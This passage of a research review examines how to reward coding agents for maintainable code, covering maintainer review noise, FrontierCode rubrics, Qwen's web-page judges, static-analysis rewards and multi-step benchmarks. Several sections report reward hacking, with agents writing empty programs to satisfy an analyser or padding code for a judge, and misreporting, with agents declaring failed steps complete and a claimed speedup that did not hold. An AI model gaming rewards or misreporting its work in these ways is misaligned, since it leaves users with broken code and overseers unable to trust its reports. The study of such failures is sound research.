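The maintainers also worked without the project's automated checks. METR told them the patches had passed tests, but they had no tool to flag formatting faults. An agent could normally fix many of these faults before a person saw the patch. Some quality rejections may therefore concern faults that a trainer could easily remove without human judgement.

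### How noisy is a maintainer's verdict?

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which had already been merged. If a trainer used maintainers' decisions as the reward and that rate carried over, nearly a third of patches as good as these would get a zero. Many of those rejections would be close calls. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they considered at least half of the ones they rejected nearly finished.

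Reviewers also disagree in ordinary work. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) studied 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions it examined received both positive and negative scores. Merged patches with this disagreement had involved one or two more reviewers on average than patches without it.

Extra reviewers reduce noise, but each adds to the cost. Suppose two patches for the same task both pass the tests, but only one is mergeable. Each reviewer accepts the mergeable patch with 68% probability, as METR's baseline suggests, and the other with 20% probability, which is a guess. If the reviewers decide independently and the majority wins, the results are as follows.

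| Reviewers per patch | Mergeable patch accepted | Unmergeable patch accepted | Only the mergeable patch accepted | Only the unmergeable patch accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 54% | 6% | 1× |
| 3 | 76% | 10% | 68% | 3% | 3× |
| 5 | 81% | 6% | 76% | 1% | 5× |
| 9 | 87% | 2% | 86% | 0.2% | 9× |

With one reviewer, the reward favours the right patch 54% of the time, favours the wrong one 6% of the time, and is the same for both 40% of the time. Three reviewers do better, but they would increase review time per training update from about 340 hours to more than 1,000. Using the share of reviewers who accept as the reward, instead of a majority vote, doesn't avoid the extra review time. Random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of reviewers, so halving the noise takes four times as many reviewers.

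This calculation is optimistic if the reviewers share preferences. At the extreme, every maintainer might accept the same 68% of human patches and reject the same 32%, in which case extra reviewers would change nothing. METR's study cannot show whether maintainers agree in this way or disagree at random, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch.

### Can training work with noisy verdicts?

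Training can tolerate some noise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training that compares attempts at the same task, and found that its direction depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of good attempts that the grader accepts and FPR is the share of bad attempts that it accepts. If $J$ is positive, the model improves, though more slowly as $J$ gets smaller. If $J$ is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments on small Python tasks showed the predicted change at zero. In the example above, $J$ is 0.48 for one reviewer and 0.65 for three, so even one reviewer would push training in the right direction. But METR's 68% is an estimate of TPR only, and the 20% for FPR is invented.

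Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted test rewards while training a small model on short Python problems. When they gave each task a 30% chance of having the test results for all its attempts reversed together, the final score was about 2 points below that of clean training. At 40%, it fell substantially. A maintainer's errors would more often affect one patch and not another, which is closer to the runs where Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual attempts. In those runs, a 10% error rate already lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though that setting had only two training runs.

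Consistent errors are more worrying than random ones. If a maintainer always rejects a certain harmless style, the model will learn to avoid it, and more verdicts from the same person will reinforce that avoidance. Trainers can correct for a grader's error rates if they can estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for reasoning tasks. To do the same for maintainers, trainers would first need another way to tell which patches were truly mergeable.

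So random noise alone doesn't rule out rewards based on maintainers' verdicts. If the noise is mostly random and $J$ is positive, a trainer with a fixed budget might do better to have one person review each of many patches than to have several people review each of a few. The cost of reviewing enough patches is still a larger obstacle than the noise.

Reviewers may agree more often when the questions are narrower. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) had two people judge 150 automated checks of projects' written rules, deciding for example whether each check matched the rule it was meant to enforce. They agreed on 94% of the verdicts. Both accepted most of the checks, so they would often have agreed by chance, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was still 0.72. Judging these checks is a different task from deciding whether to merge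 a patch, so the agreement figures for the two tasks are not directly comparable. They do suggest one reason to write down maintainers' standards and have a model apply them, as FrontierCode does.

### What an acceptance records about understanding

METR asked its maintainers for a decision, the main reason for any rejection, how close the patch was to mergeable, how long the review took, how long they would need to write the patch themselves, and how confident they were in the decision. None of these questions required them to explain the patch or predict how it would handle a new input.

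A rejection for poor quality may mean that the reviewer found the code hard to follow, so maintainers' verdicts probably favour readable code to some extent. An acceptance is weaker evidence about readability, since the maintainer may have relied on knowing that the tests had passed. The decisions were also hypothetical, so no reviewer would have to maintain the code afterwards.

Real merges are not reliable evidence of understanding either, even though they have consequences. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. In one case, an agent claimed to have cut a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter speed test, and another approved the change. The project merged it 1.1 hours after the agent opened the pull request, and nobody reported running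 the measurement again.

Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 other merged fixes of this kind. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. Some maintainers may have noticed and accepted those changes, but the project's merge history does not show whether they did.

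## Maintainers' standards written as rubrics and applied by a model: FrontierCode

METR's maintainers had to read every patch they judged. Maintainers could instead write down in advance what they would accept for a task, and software could then apply those standards to any number of patches. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark this way and released it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The whole set therefore took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

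The maintainers chose the tasks by hand, from chains of several pull requests and from free-form requests. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and come with the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

Cognition also trains its own coding models and ranks them on FrontierCode against its competitors' models, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

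### Six criteria

| Criterion | What a good patch does | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Solves the problem | Runs the maintainer's tests |
| Regression safety | Breaks nothing that worked before | Runs commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Passes the project's build, formatting and style tools | Runs commands that must finish without an error |
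| Test correctness | Includes tests that capture the desired behaviour | Runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Touches only what it needs to | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
| Code quality | Follows the project's conventions, uses sound design and stays readable | Has a language model score the patch against a written instruction |

For complex tasks, Cognition has a language model adjust the tests, or the application code, to fit the names and wording the agent chose. This makes the tests less likely to be too strict, but the model's adjustments could hide a real fault.

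Running the agent's test on the unfixed code catches tests that pass whether or not the bug is present. Lu and colleagues describe this run as a check that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test, but an ineffective test can also fail on the old code. If a patch adds a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function does not exist there, even if the test never checks the result.

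The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault that would stop a merge, such as wrong behaviour, slow performance or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, type safety and readability, which would not necessarily stop one. The maintainer also gives the criteria weights, and the score works out as

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

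where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $p_i$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the blockers carry 6 points out of 10, readability 3 and type safety 1 (these weights are invented). A patch that clears the blockers and is type-safe but hard to read scores 0.7. A very readable patch that fails one blocker scores 0. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which counts every patch that clears the blockers, so a patch can pass even if it is hard to read.

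### Two patches that print the same text

In one task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error. The agent must use this function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines. One blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

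```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

The two versions print the same text, so testing the output can't distinguish them. But wherever Claude's version prints a long warning, it relies on `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` writing to the same place. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

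The rubric separates these patches by a fault that matters to whoever maintains the code, but it is debatable whether that fault deserves a zero. The instruction was to use the function wherever the code printed "warning:" and a message, and the later lines have no such prefix. Another maintainer might have asked for a one-minute correction, or merged the patch and fixed it themselves. Because this maintainer made the fault a blocker, Claude's patch gets the same score as one that does not compile.

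### How reliable are the grades?

Cognition tests the rubrics extensively for faults. Each rubric's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a wrong solution accepted. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes four solutions of different quality, meant to span scores from 0 to 100%, to check that the rubric separates them. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher review the result, and the researchers attempt a random subset of the tasks themselves.

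Lu and colleagues use the 81% figure for two different claims. In one place, they say FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. In another, they say FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which would include false negatives as well. Suppose an older benchmark accepts 20 of every 100 bad patches and rejects 30 of every 100 good ones. An 81% cut in false positives would leave about 4 wrong acceptances, and might leave all 30 wrong rejections. An 81% cut in both kinds of error would also reduce the wrong rejections to about 6. SWE-bench Pro is also easy to improve on, given what OpenAI's audit found.

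Lu and colleagues also claim that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. They report no experiment in which maintainers reviewed the graded patches without seeing the scores, which would have tested this claim directly. They also give no score for human-written patches, which METR used as a baseline for its merge gap. Without that score, readers can't tell how far an agent that scores 34% on FrontierCode falls short of a competent human contributor.

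### Scores at launch and since

Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the average at the model's best level. It published results for Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

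Because the sets overlap, the low Diamond score is weak evidence of how models do on a typical task. If Claude's best effort level was the same for all three sets, its scores imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. So the best model in June already met most of the maintainers' written standards on the easiest third of the benchmark.

Cognition has revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a zero to any run that used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contains the solution. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so its listing is not an independent measurement. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, gives results for both revisions:

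| Model | Version 1.1, Main set | Version 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. The rise in the best Main score from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October reflects both better models and changes to the benchmark. Version 2.0's reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than version 1.1's, and its tasks have 43% more blockers, so the fall in scores between those versions does not mean the models got worse. Extra blockers lower scores quickly because a patch must meet all of them. If a patch had an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker, it would meet all of them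 60% of the time with 10 blockers and 49% of the time with 14.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instruction and the existing code. For example, if the instruction reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

### Rubrics in Cognition's own training

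Like Cursor, which rewards style and succinctness, Cognition trains its models on more than correct behaviour. In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (October 2025), Teo, Jha and colleagues argued that models rewarded only for passing tests have no incentive to write good code, and end up writing verbose code with needless error handling. Cognition therefore worked with senior engineers and open-source maintainers to build training tasks with three kinds of grader: ordinary tests, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser. Many tasks use all three.

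This shows that rubrics shaped the training, but not how much they helped, because Teo and colleagues did not compare the quality of code from models trained with and without rubrics. They described the training as relatively small in scale and expected larger effects on code quality in later models.

A rubric score could give training information that a test reward lacks. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. Two fail a blocker and score 0, and the other two clear the blockers and score 1.0 and 0.7. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, a test reward of 1, 1, 0, 0 gives both passing patches +0.5. The rubric scores have a mean of 0.425, so the better patch gets +0.575 and the weaker one +0.275. Scores can also differ when all four attempts clear the blockers, so the agent can keep learning from a task it always solves.

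Cognition's more recent reward has a different form. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives it as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the size of the penalty at effort level $e$. A rubric can affect $S$ only by helping to decide whether an attempt counts as a success. Among successful attempts, the cheapest gets the highest reward, even if another is easier to read. An agent might save money by writing a new function without searching the project for an existing one. Unless the definition of success rules out that kind of duplication, this formula would favour it.

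Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, so the difference between the two models' scores shows what that training added. SWE-2 leads by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2, so Cognition does not seem to have tuned the model narrowly to the older tasks. The model may still have learned a style that Cognition's graders favour, because the same company designed the training and both versions of the benchmark. Cognition's training and benchmark work also shared some contributors. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, thank five contractors for their work on data and tooling, and Lu and colleagues credit the same five as outside contributors to FrontierCode. This overlap doesn't show that Cognition trained on benchmark tasks, but a test of whether the models meet maintainers' standards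 in general would need maintainers who had no part in the training.

A grader given only the finished patch also cannot assess how the agent worked. Baronio and colleagues report that large-scale reinforcement learning made SWE-1.6 overthink and check its own work excessively. It also learned to search code with complex commands, which made its actions harder for users to follow and required their approval every 10 to 20 seconds.

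### Rubrics that a model writes

Written standards save much time over direct review only if trainers use them many times. At ten minutes a review, the 40 hours spent on one task's rubric would cover 240 patches. With 16 attempts each time, a trainer would have to use the same task 15 times before FrontierCode's method took less time than having maintainers review the attempts. A benchmark soon reaches 240 attempts per task, because every new model makes five at each effort level. But writing rubrics of this standard for the 807,693 tasks in *SWE-Universe* would take about 32 million hours.

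*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) avoids this expense by having a model write the criteria. An agent explores the repository and writes a rubric for the issue, and a model then scores patches against it without running any tests. Scale Labs reports that the scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the real tests, meaning that a randomly chosen passing patch had about an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one. When the best of 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue was chosen by rubric score, one Qwen coding model solved 54.2% of the issues, at least 3.5 percentage points more than with the other selection methods. Performance dropped significantly if the agent wrote the rubric without exploring the repository.

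The rubrics also flagged unnecessary edits and unhandled edge cases in patches that passed the tests, and a maintainer might raise the same objections. But no maintainer wrote the criteria, since the method produces rubrics cheaply by leaving out the human judgement that FrontierCode paid for. The rubrics' agreement with tests cannot show whether a maintainer would agree with the objections.

### Qwen's judges for web pages

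Tests are a particularly poor guide to an agent's work on the frontend, the part of a web application that people see and use, because a page can run without errors and still look bad or have a broken menu. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team first used a static judge, a language model that checks the source code and screenshots of the page against a checklist. The checklists averaged 25.9 items, of which 37.7% covered function and 19.0% covered content. The rest covered visual quality, layout, user experience and technical matters.

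The team compared the judge with human annotators on 671 tasks and eight models. The rank correlation was 0.81 with one Qwen model as the judge and 0.905 with another, where 1 means the same order. Kendall's tau, also given in the results, implies that the judge and annotators ranked 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models the same way, if there were no ties. The two judge models agreed on at least 27 pairs, so they probably shared most of their errors, and combining their scores would remove few of them.

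Training compares attempts at the same task. This is harder than ranking models, where mistakes about individual pages tend to average out over hundreds of tasks. The team also reports a "battle agreement" of 34% to 41% over 15,698 comparisons. If a battle is a comparison between two models' pages for one task, as the name suggests, the judge and annotators disagreed more often than they agreed. Ties may explain some of this, since a judge that gives two pages equal scores cannot match a person who prefers one. But a judge could rank the eight models well and still give unreliable rewards within a group of attempts.

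The team found that human annotators also agreed with one another more often when they had a rubric, partly because it countered a tendency to prefer impressive-looking pages that did not work properly.

When the team used static judges as the reward, the agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The reward was meant to improve quality, but it resulted in more code for people to read and maintain.

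The team's replacement operates the page. A planning model receives a description of the page's elements and keyboard controls and writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries out the list and records the screen and the changes to the page. A judge model then scores images from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist. The planner writes all the actions at once because an agent that chose them one by one would cost more and compound its mistakes.

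With this interactive judge as the reward, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable. The team says this is because the reward depends on what the page does when someone uses it, so extra code that changes nothing on the screen should gain little. However, the judge still receives the source code, so the design reduces the incentive to pad it but may not remove it.

The team also had the interactive judge select from four attempts at each task, and trained a version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the selected attempts. The model's score on an internal benchmark with human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the model before this extra training, so some of the gain may come from the additional practice rather than the selection. The team says it then used the reward in the full training of Qwen-Max. The human evaluation is some evidence that a reward based on rubrics can produce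 results people prefer, but it is little evidence about maintainability, because people can rate a web page without reading its code.

### An AI reviewer that selects training data

For tasks in which an agent builds a whole project from a written specification, the Qwen team uses an AI reviewer. This agent inspects the code over several rounds and gives it a score, with 8 or above counting as a pass. The team used it to choose training examples for a smaller model, which scored 11.41 before training:

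| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the AI reviewer | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All examples, without the reviewer | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Training on the reviewer's selection scored 1.91 points higher than training on a random selection of the same size. Training on all the examples scored higher still but took more computing, so the reviewer is most useful when examples or computing time are scarce.

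Using such a reviewer as a reward in reinforcement learning would be more demanding than using it as a filter, because a reward has to rank attempts correctly. A filter mainly has to keep out bad examples, and discarding some good ones does little harm. The team points out that learning would nearly stop if an overly critical reviewer gave every attempt a similarly low score, because no attempt would stand out from its group. Qwen 3.7 Plus was also inconsistent as a reviewer, and its accuracy at picking the best attempt varied by about 10 points in either direction between runs.

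The team compared candidate reviewers by how well their scores matched unit-test results, so its AI reviewer substitutes for tests that nobody has written. A high score from it is not evidence that a maintainer would want the code.

### What a written standard leaves out

A rubric contains only the objections that its author foresaw or that somebody found while trying to cheat it, whereas a maintainer reading a patch can object to something nobody had thought of. The rubric's omissions matter more in training than in a benchmark, because an agent in training makes many more attempts and learns to exploit whichever omissions raise its reward.

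A maintainer's verdict may depend on mood or on how carefully they read. A written rubric removes some of that randomness, but it turns one author's preferences into a rule for every attempt, and consistent errors are more worrying in training than random ones. Cognition's reviews by other developers should remove some of these preferences. Having several maintainers of the same project write rubrics separately would show how many remain.

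A rubric also isn't a record of what a project accepted. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, up from 60% in the original version. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability. The revised solutions may well be better, but they reflect what maintainers and Cognition's reviewers decided after many hours of study, which is a different standard from the one maintainers apply to an ordinary pull request.

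Cognition wants agents to write maintainable code that the user can understand. FrontierCode approximates this by having a language model judge how readable the patch is. But a model may easily follow code that would confuse a human reader, and it may already know a library that the reader has never used. Checking whether the scores reflect human understanding would require giving people patches with high and low readability scores and seeing which ones they could explain.

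With METR's method, at least one person read each patch, whereas FrontierCode's graders can give a patch full marks before anyone has read it. The rubric's author understood the problem and at least one good solution, but the agent may have solved it another way. In the invoice example, a maintainer would have had to learn why halves go to the nearest even cent to write a rubric for the rounding fix, but a colleague would not have to learn this to merge an agent's patch with a perfect score.

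## Quality measured without a person: program analysis and later changes

A FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours of developers' time to build. Two less laborious methods score code quality without asking anyone about the particular task. One runs a program that inspects the code for known kinds of fault. The other asks an agent to make a further change to the code and checks whether it succeeds.

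### Rewards from program analysis

A static analyser is a program that examines code without running it. People wrote its rules, so it reflects some human judgement, but only about code in general, for example that a function should declare the type of value it returns. It can't detect that the agent should have used an address function the project already has.

*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) already used static checkers in training, partly because they work where no tests exist. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined the two signals in a method called REAL. Its reward is

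$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

where $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests the program passes, $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyser finds no fault and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A program that does not run gets −1. For maintainability, the analyser is MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type declarations in Python. For security, the team wrote detectors for 18 known weaknesses.

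The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters did on 519 short programming problems after different kinds of training.

| Reward in training | Passes the tests | Passes the analyser | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Analyser only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone did not change the share of programs that passed the analyser. On a second set of problems, about database queries, it reduced the share of programs free of the targeted security weakness from 88.2% to 5.9%, while REAL raised it to 100%. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model only for passing tests can worsen a property the tests don't check.

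It is harder to tell how much the maintainability gain means. A solution fails the analyser's check if it lacks a single type declaration, so a model could improve a great deal just by learning to declare types. The solutions average 152 tokens, which leaves little room for good or bad design. The same analyser supplied the reward and scored the results, and Yao and colleagues report no check by human readers.

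When the reward depends only on the analyser's result, a model can earn it without writing working code. In early experiments, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain nothing for the analyser to flag. The smallest model trained this way passed the analyser 99.8% of the time and the tests 4.4% of the time.

### A quality score that people checked

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, added a graded score to group-relative training. They combined existing analysers with their own to look for excessive complexity, unused code, missing documentation, security holes and slow operations. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 (for information) to 10 (critical). If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is $1/(1+W)$. The reward is then

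$$r = 0.2\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{quality}}$$

The analysis takes well under a second per attempt. The researchers trained three small models on 200 generated Python problems and compared each with a version trained without the quality score.

| Model | Quality score | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
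| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

According to the paper's conclusion, correctness did not fall, but OLMo's dropped by almost 9 points. The reward weights may have contributed. Under the published formulas, a well-formatted program that fails every test but has no findings receives a reward of 0.70, while one that passes every test but has two low-severity findings (weight 1 each) receives about 0.67.

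To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed expert annotators unlabelled pairs of solutions from the two Qwen versions, in random order. The annotators chose the solution from the model trained on quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 71.6% to 84.3%. So the score tracked something that people also preferred, at least in short programs by one model. But the annotators were only asked to click on the snippet they thought was of higher quality. They didn't have to explain or change the code, and visible features such as type declarations may have swayed their choice. One of the published examples from the quality-trained model calculates a hash of its input and never uses the hash.

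Static analysis can also raise a reward that is otherwise stuck at zero. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small code model on the score from Pylint, a common Python checker, instead of test results. The model's score on one set of simple problems rose to 67.1, compared with 53.9 with a test reward, but it gained only 0.6 points on a harder set. They again measured whether the code passed tests, so the result doesn't show whether it became easier to read.

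### When the quality score decides everything

Suppose four patches all pass the tests and one of them earns a quality bonus of 0.2. The full group-relative formula gives that patch +1.73 and the other three −0.58, the same values as with the earlier bonus of 0.02 for tidy style, because the size of the bonus cancels out.

| Rewards | Advantages, full formula | Advantages, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
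| 1.2, 1, 0, 0 | +1.17, +0.81, −0.99, −0.99 | +0.65, +0.45, −0.55, −0.55 |
| 1.2, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the tests still determine most of what the model learns, and a wrongly awarded bonus only shifts some credit between two working patches. In the second row, the quality score alone determines what the model learns, so nothing else in the reward corrects for a mistaken score. Subtracting only the mean, as Cursor does, makes each mistaken update smaller but doesn't change its direction.

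An agent could improve cyclomatic complexity, one of the measures in Robeyns and Aitchison's score, while making code harder to understand. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one, and tools often flag a function that scores above 10. A function that works out a delivery charge with 12 decisions would score 13. An agent could cut it into four functions at arbitrary points, with three decisions in each. Each function would then score 4, the tests would still pass and the warning would disappear. But a person who wanted to know why a parcel to Norway costs €14 would have to read four functions that make no sense separately and pass half-finished results to one another.

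Splitting a long function is often good practice. A developer might have made one function for weight and another for customs, which would also have removed the warning. The metric gives that split and the arbitrary one equal credit. If the arbitrary split is the only one of four passing patches to earn the bonus, training pushes the model towards it with an advantage of +1.73.

Masud and colleagues recommend gating secondary rewards in code generation, so that they count only after the code works. This would have stopped an empty program from earning them. It would not help with the delivery function, because every patch that gets through the gate passes the tests. As an agent improves, more of its groups consist entirely of passing patches, so a flaw in the metric affects more of the training.

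### Making the agent live with its code

Another way to measure quality is to ask for a further change instead of inspecting the code. If the first version was well designed, the change should be easier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on this idea, with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left behind, but it doesn't see its earlier conversation or the tests.

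In one problem, the agent has to write a program that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the core tests for each stage, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 67.3%.

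They also tracked two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function $f$ gets a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. If a program has one function with a CC of 13 and 49 lines, and another with a CC of 3 and 9 lines, their masses are 91 and 9, so erosion is 0.91. Cutting the first function into four arbitrary pieces with a CC of 4 each would bring it to zero. Nobody rewarded the agents for low erosion in this study, so they had no reason to try.

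Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python repositories, and average verbosity was 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 in the repositories. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories, so some decline is normal. Erosion rose about five times faster for the agents, but this comparison is rougher because it compares whole new features in young programs with sampled commits in established ones.

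Do these measures predict whether an agent can extend the code? Across models the answer looks like yes, since GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion and the best pass rate. But a stronger model might do better at both for separate reasons. Orlanski and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same, which gives a better comparison:

| GPT-5.5 instructed to | Stages passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
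|---|---|---|---|
| Just solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Avoid listed bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plan before coding | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The cleaner code was less eroded than the average human repository, yet the agent passed 18 stages instead of 29. With the same instruction to avoid bad habits, GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points and GPT-5.3 Codex stayed level. The extra instructions may have distracted the agent from the specification, which would hide any benefit of better structure. Still, a trainer can't assume that lowering these scores will make the next change easier.

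### Longer chains of work

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses much larger changes. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, between 5 and 15 per task, and each step has a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then upgrades it through successive versions of Lua. Other tasks speed up existing libraries, add features release by release or move old applications to newer frameworks.

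Nine models attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest completion rate, finishing all the steps in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the tasks, no model completed all the steps in any attempt. Opus passed 56.8% of individual steps. If it had passed each step independently at that rate, it would have finished a typical eight-step task only about 1% of the time, rather than 18.5%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks or attempts.

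Across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed and 14.1% when it had failed. This gap could come from bad code in the earlier step, a missing feature that the next step's grader tests again, a task that is hard throughout, or a weak model that fails most steps.

The usual way to separate these explanations is to have the agent attempt the same step starting from a correct reference solution. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) did it for 26 smaller tasks, and most of its 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher starting from the reference code than in a continuous run on their own code. But the continuous score stops at the first failure, so even an agent with well-structured code would lose points over many rounds. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the harm from bad design, and the actual harm is probably well below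 it.

The failures in *Multi-step SWE* also suggest causes other than poor design. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents often tested the code only against their own reading of the specification, so a misreading went unnoticed. The graders mostly check external behaviour and are built to ignore internal structure, so a tangled program is penalised only if the tangle causes an error or a missed speed target.

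### Has anyone trained on later changes?

The closest case is *WEAVE* (2026), which builds linked tasks from the history of real projects and uses them in group-relative training with eight attempts per task. Its reward gives the largest coefficient, 0.5, to a term for the graph of dependencies between the parts, 0.25 to finishing the whole task, and 0.15 to simple progress. This rewards an agent for getting through connected work, which could indirectly favour code that is easy to build on.

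A more direct reward would score a patch by how often other agents succeed in extending it. No published training run appears to do this, perhaps because it requires so many additional runs. Four follow-up runs on each of 16 attempts at a task would add 64 runs, making the total five times as large. Four follow-ups also give a noisy score. If agents can extend one patch 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, the better patch would score higher in about 60% of comparisons, lower in 17%, and the same in the rest.

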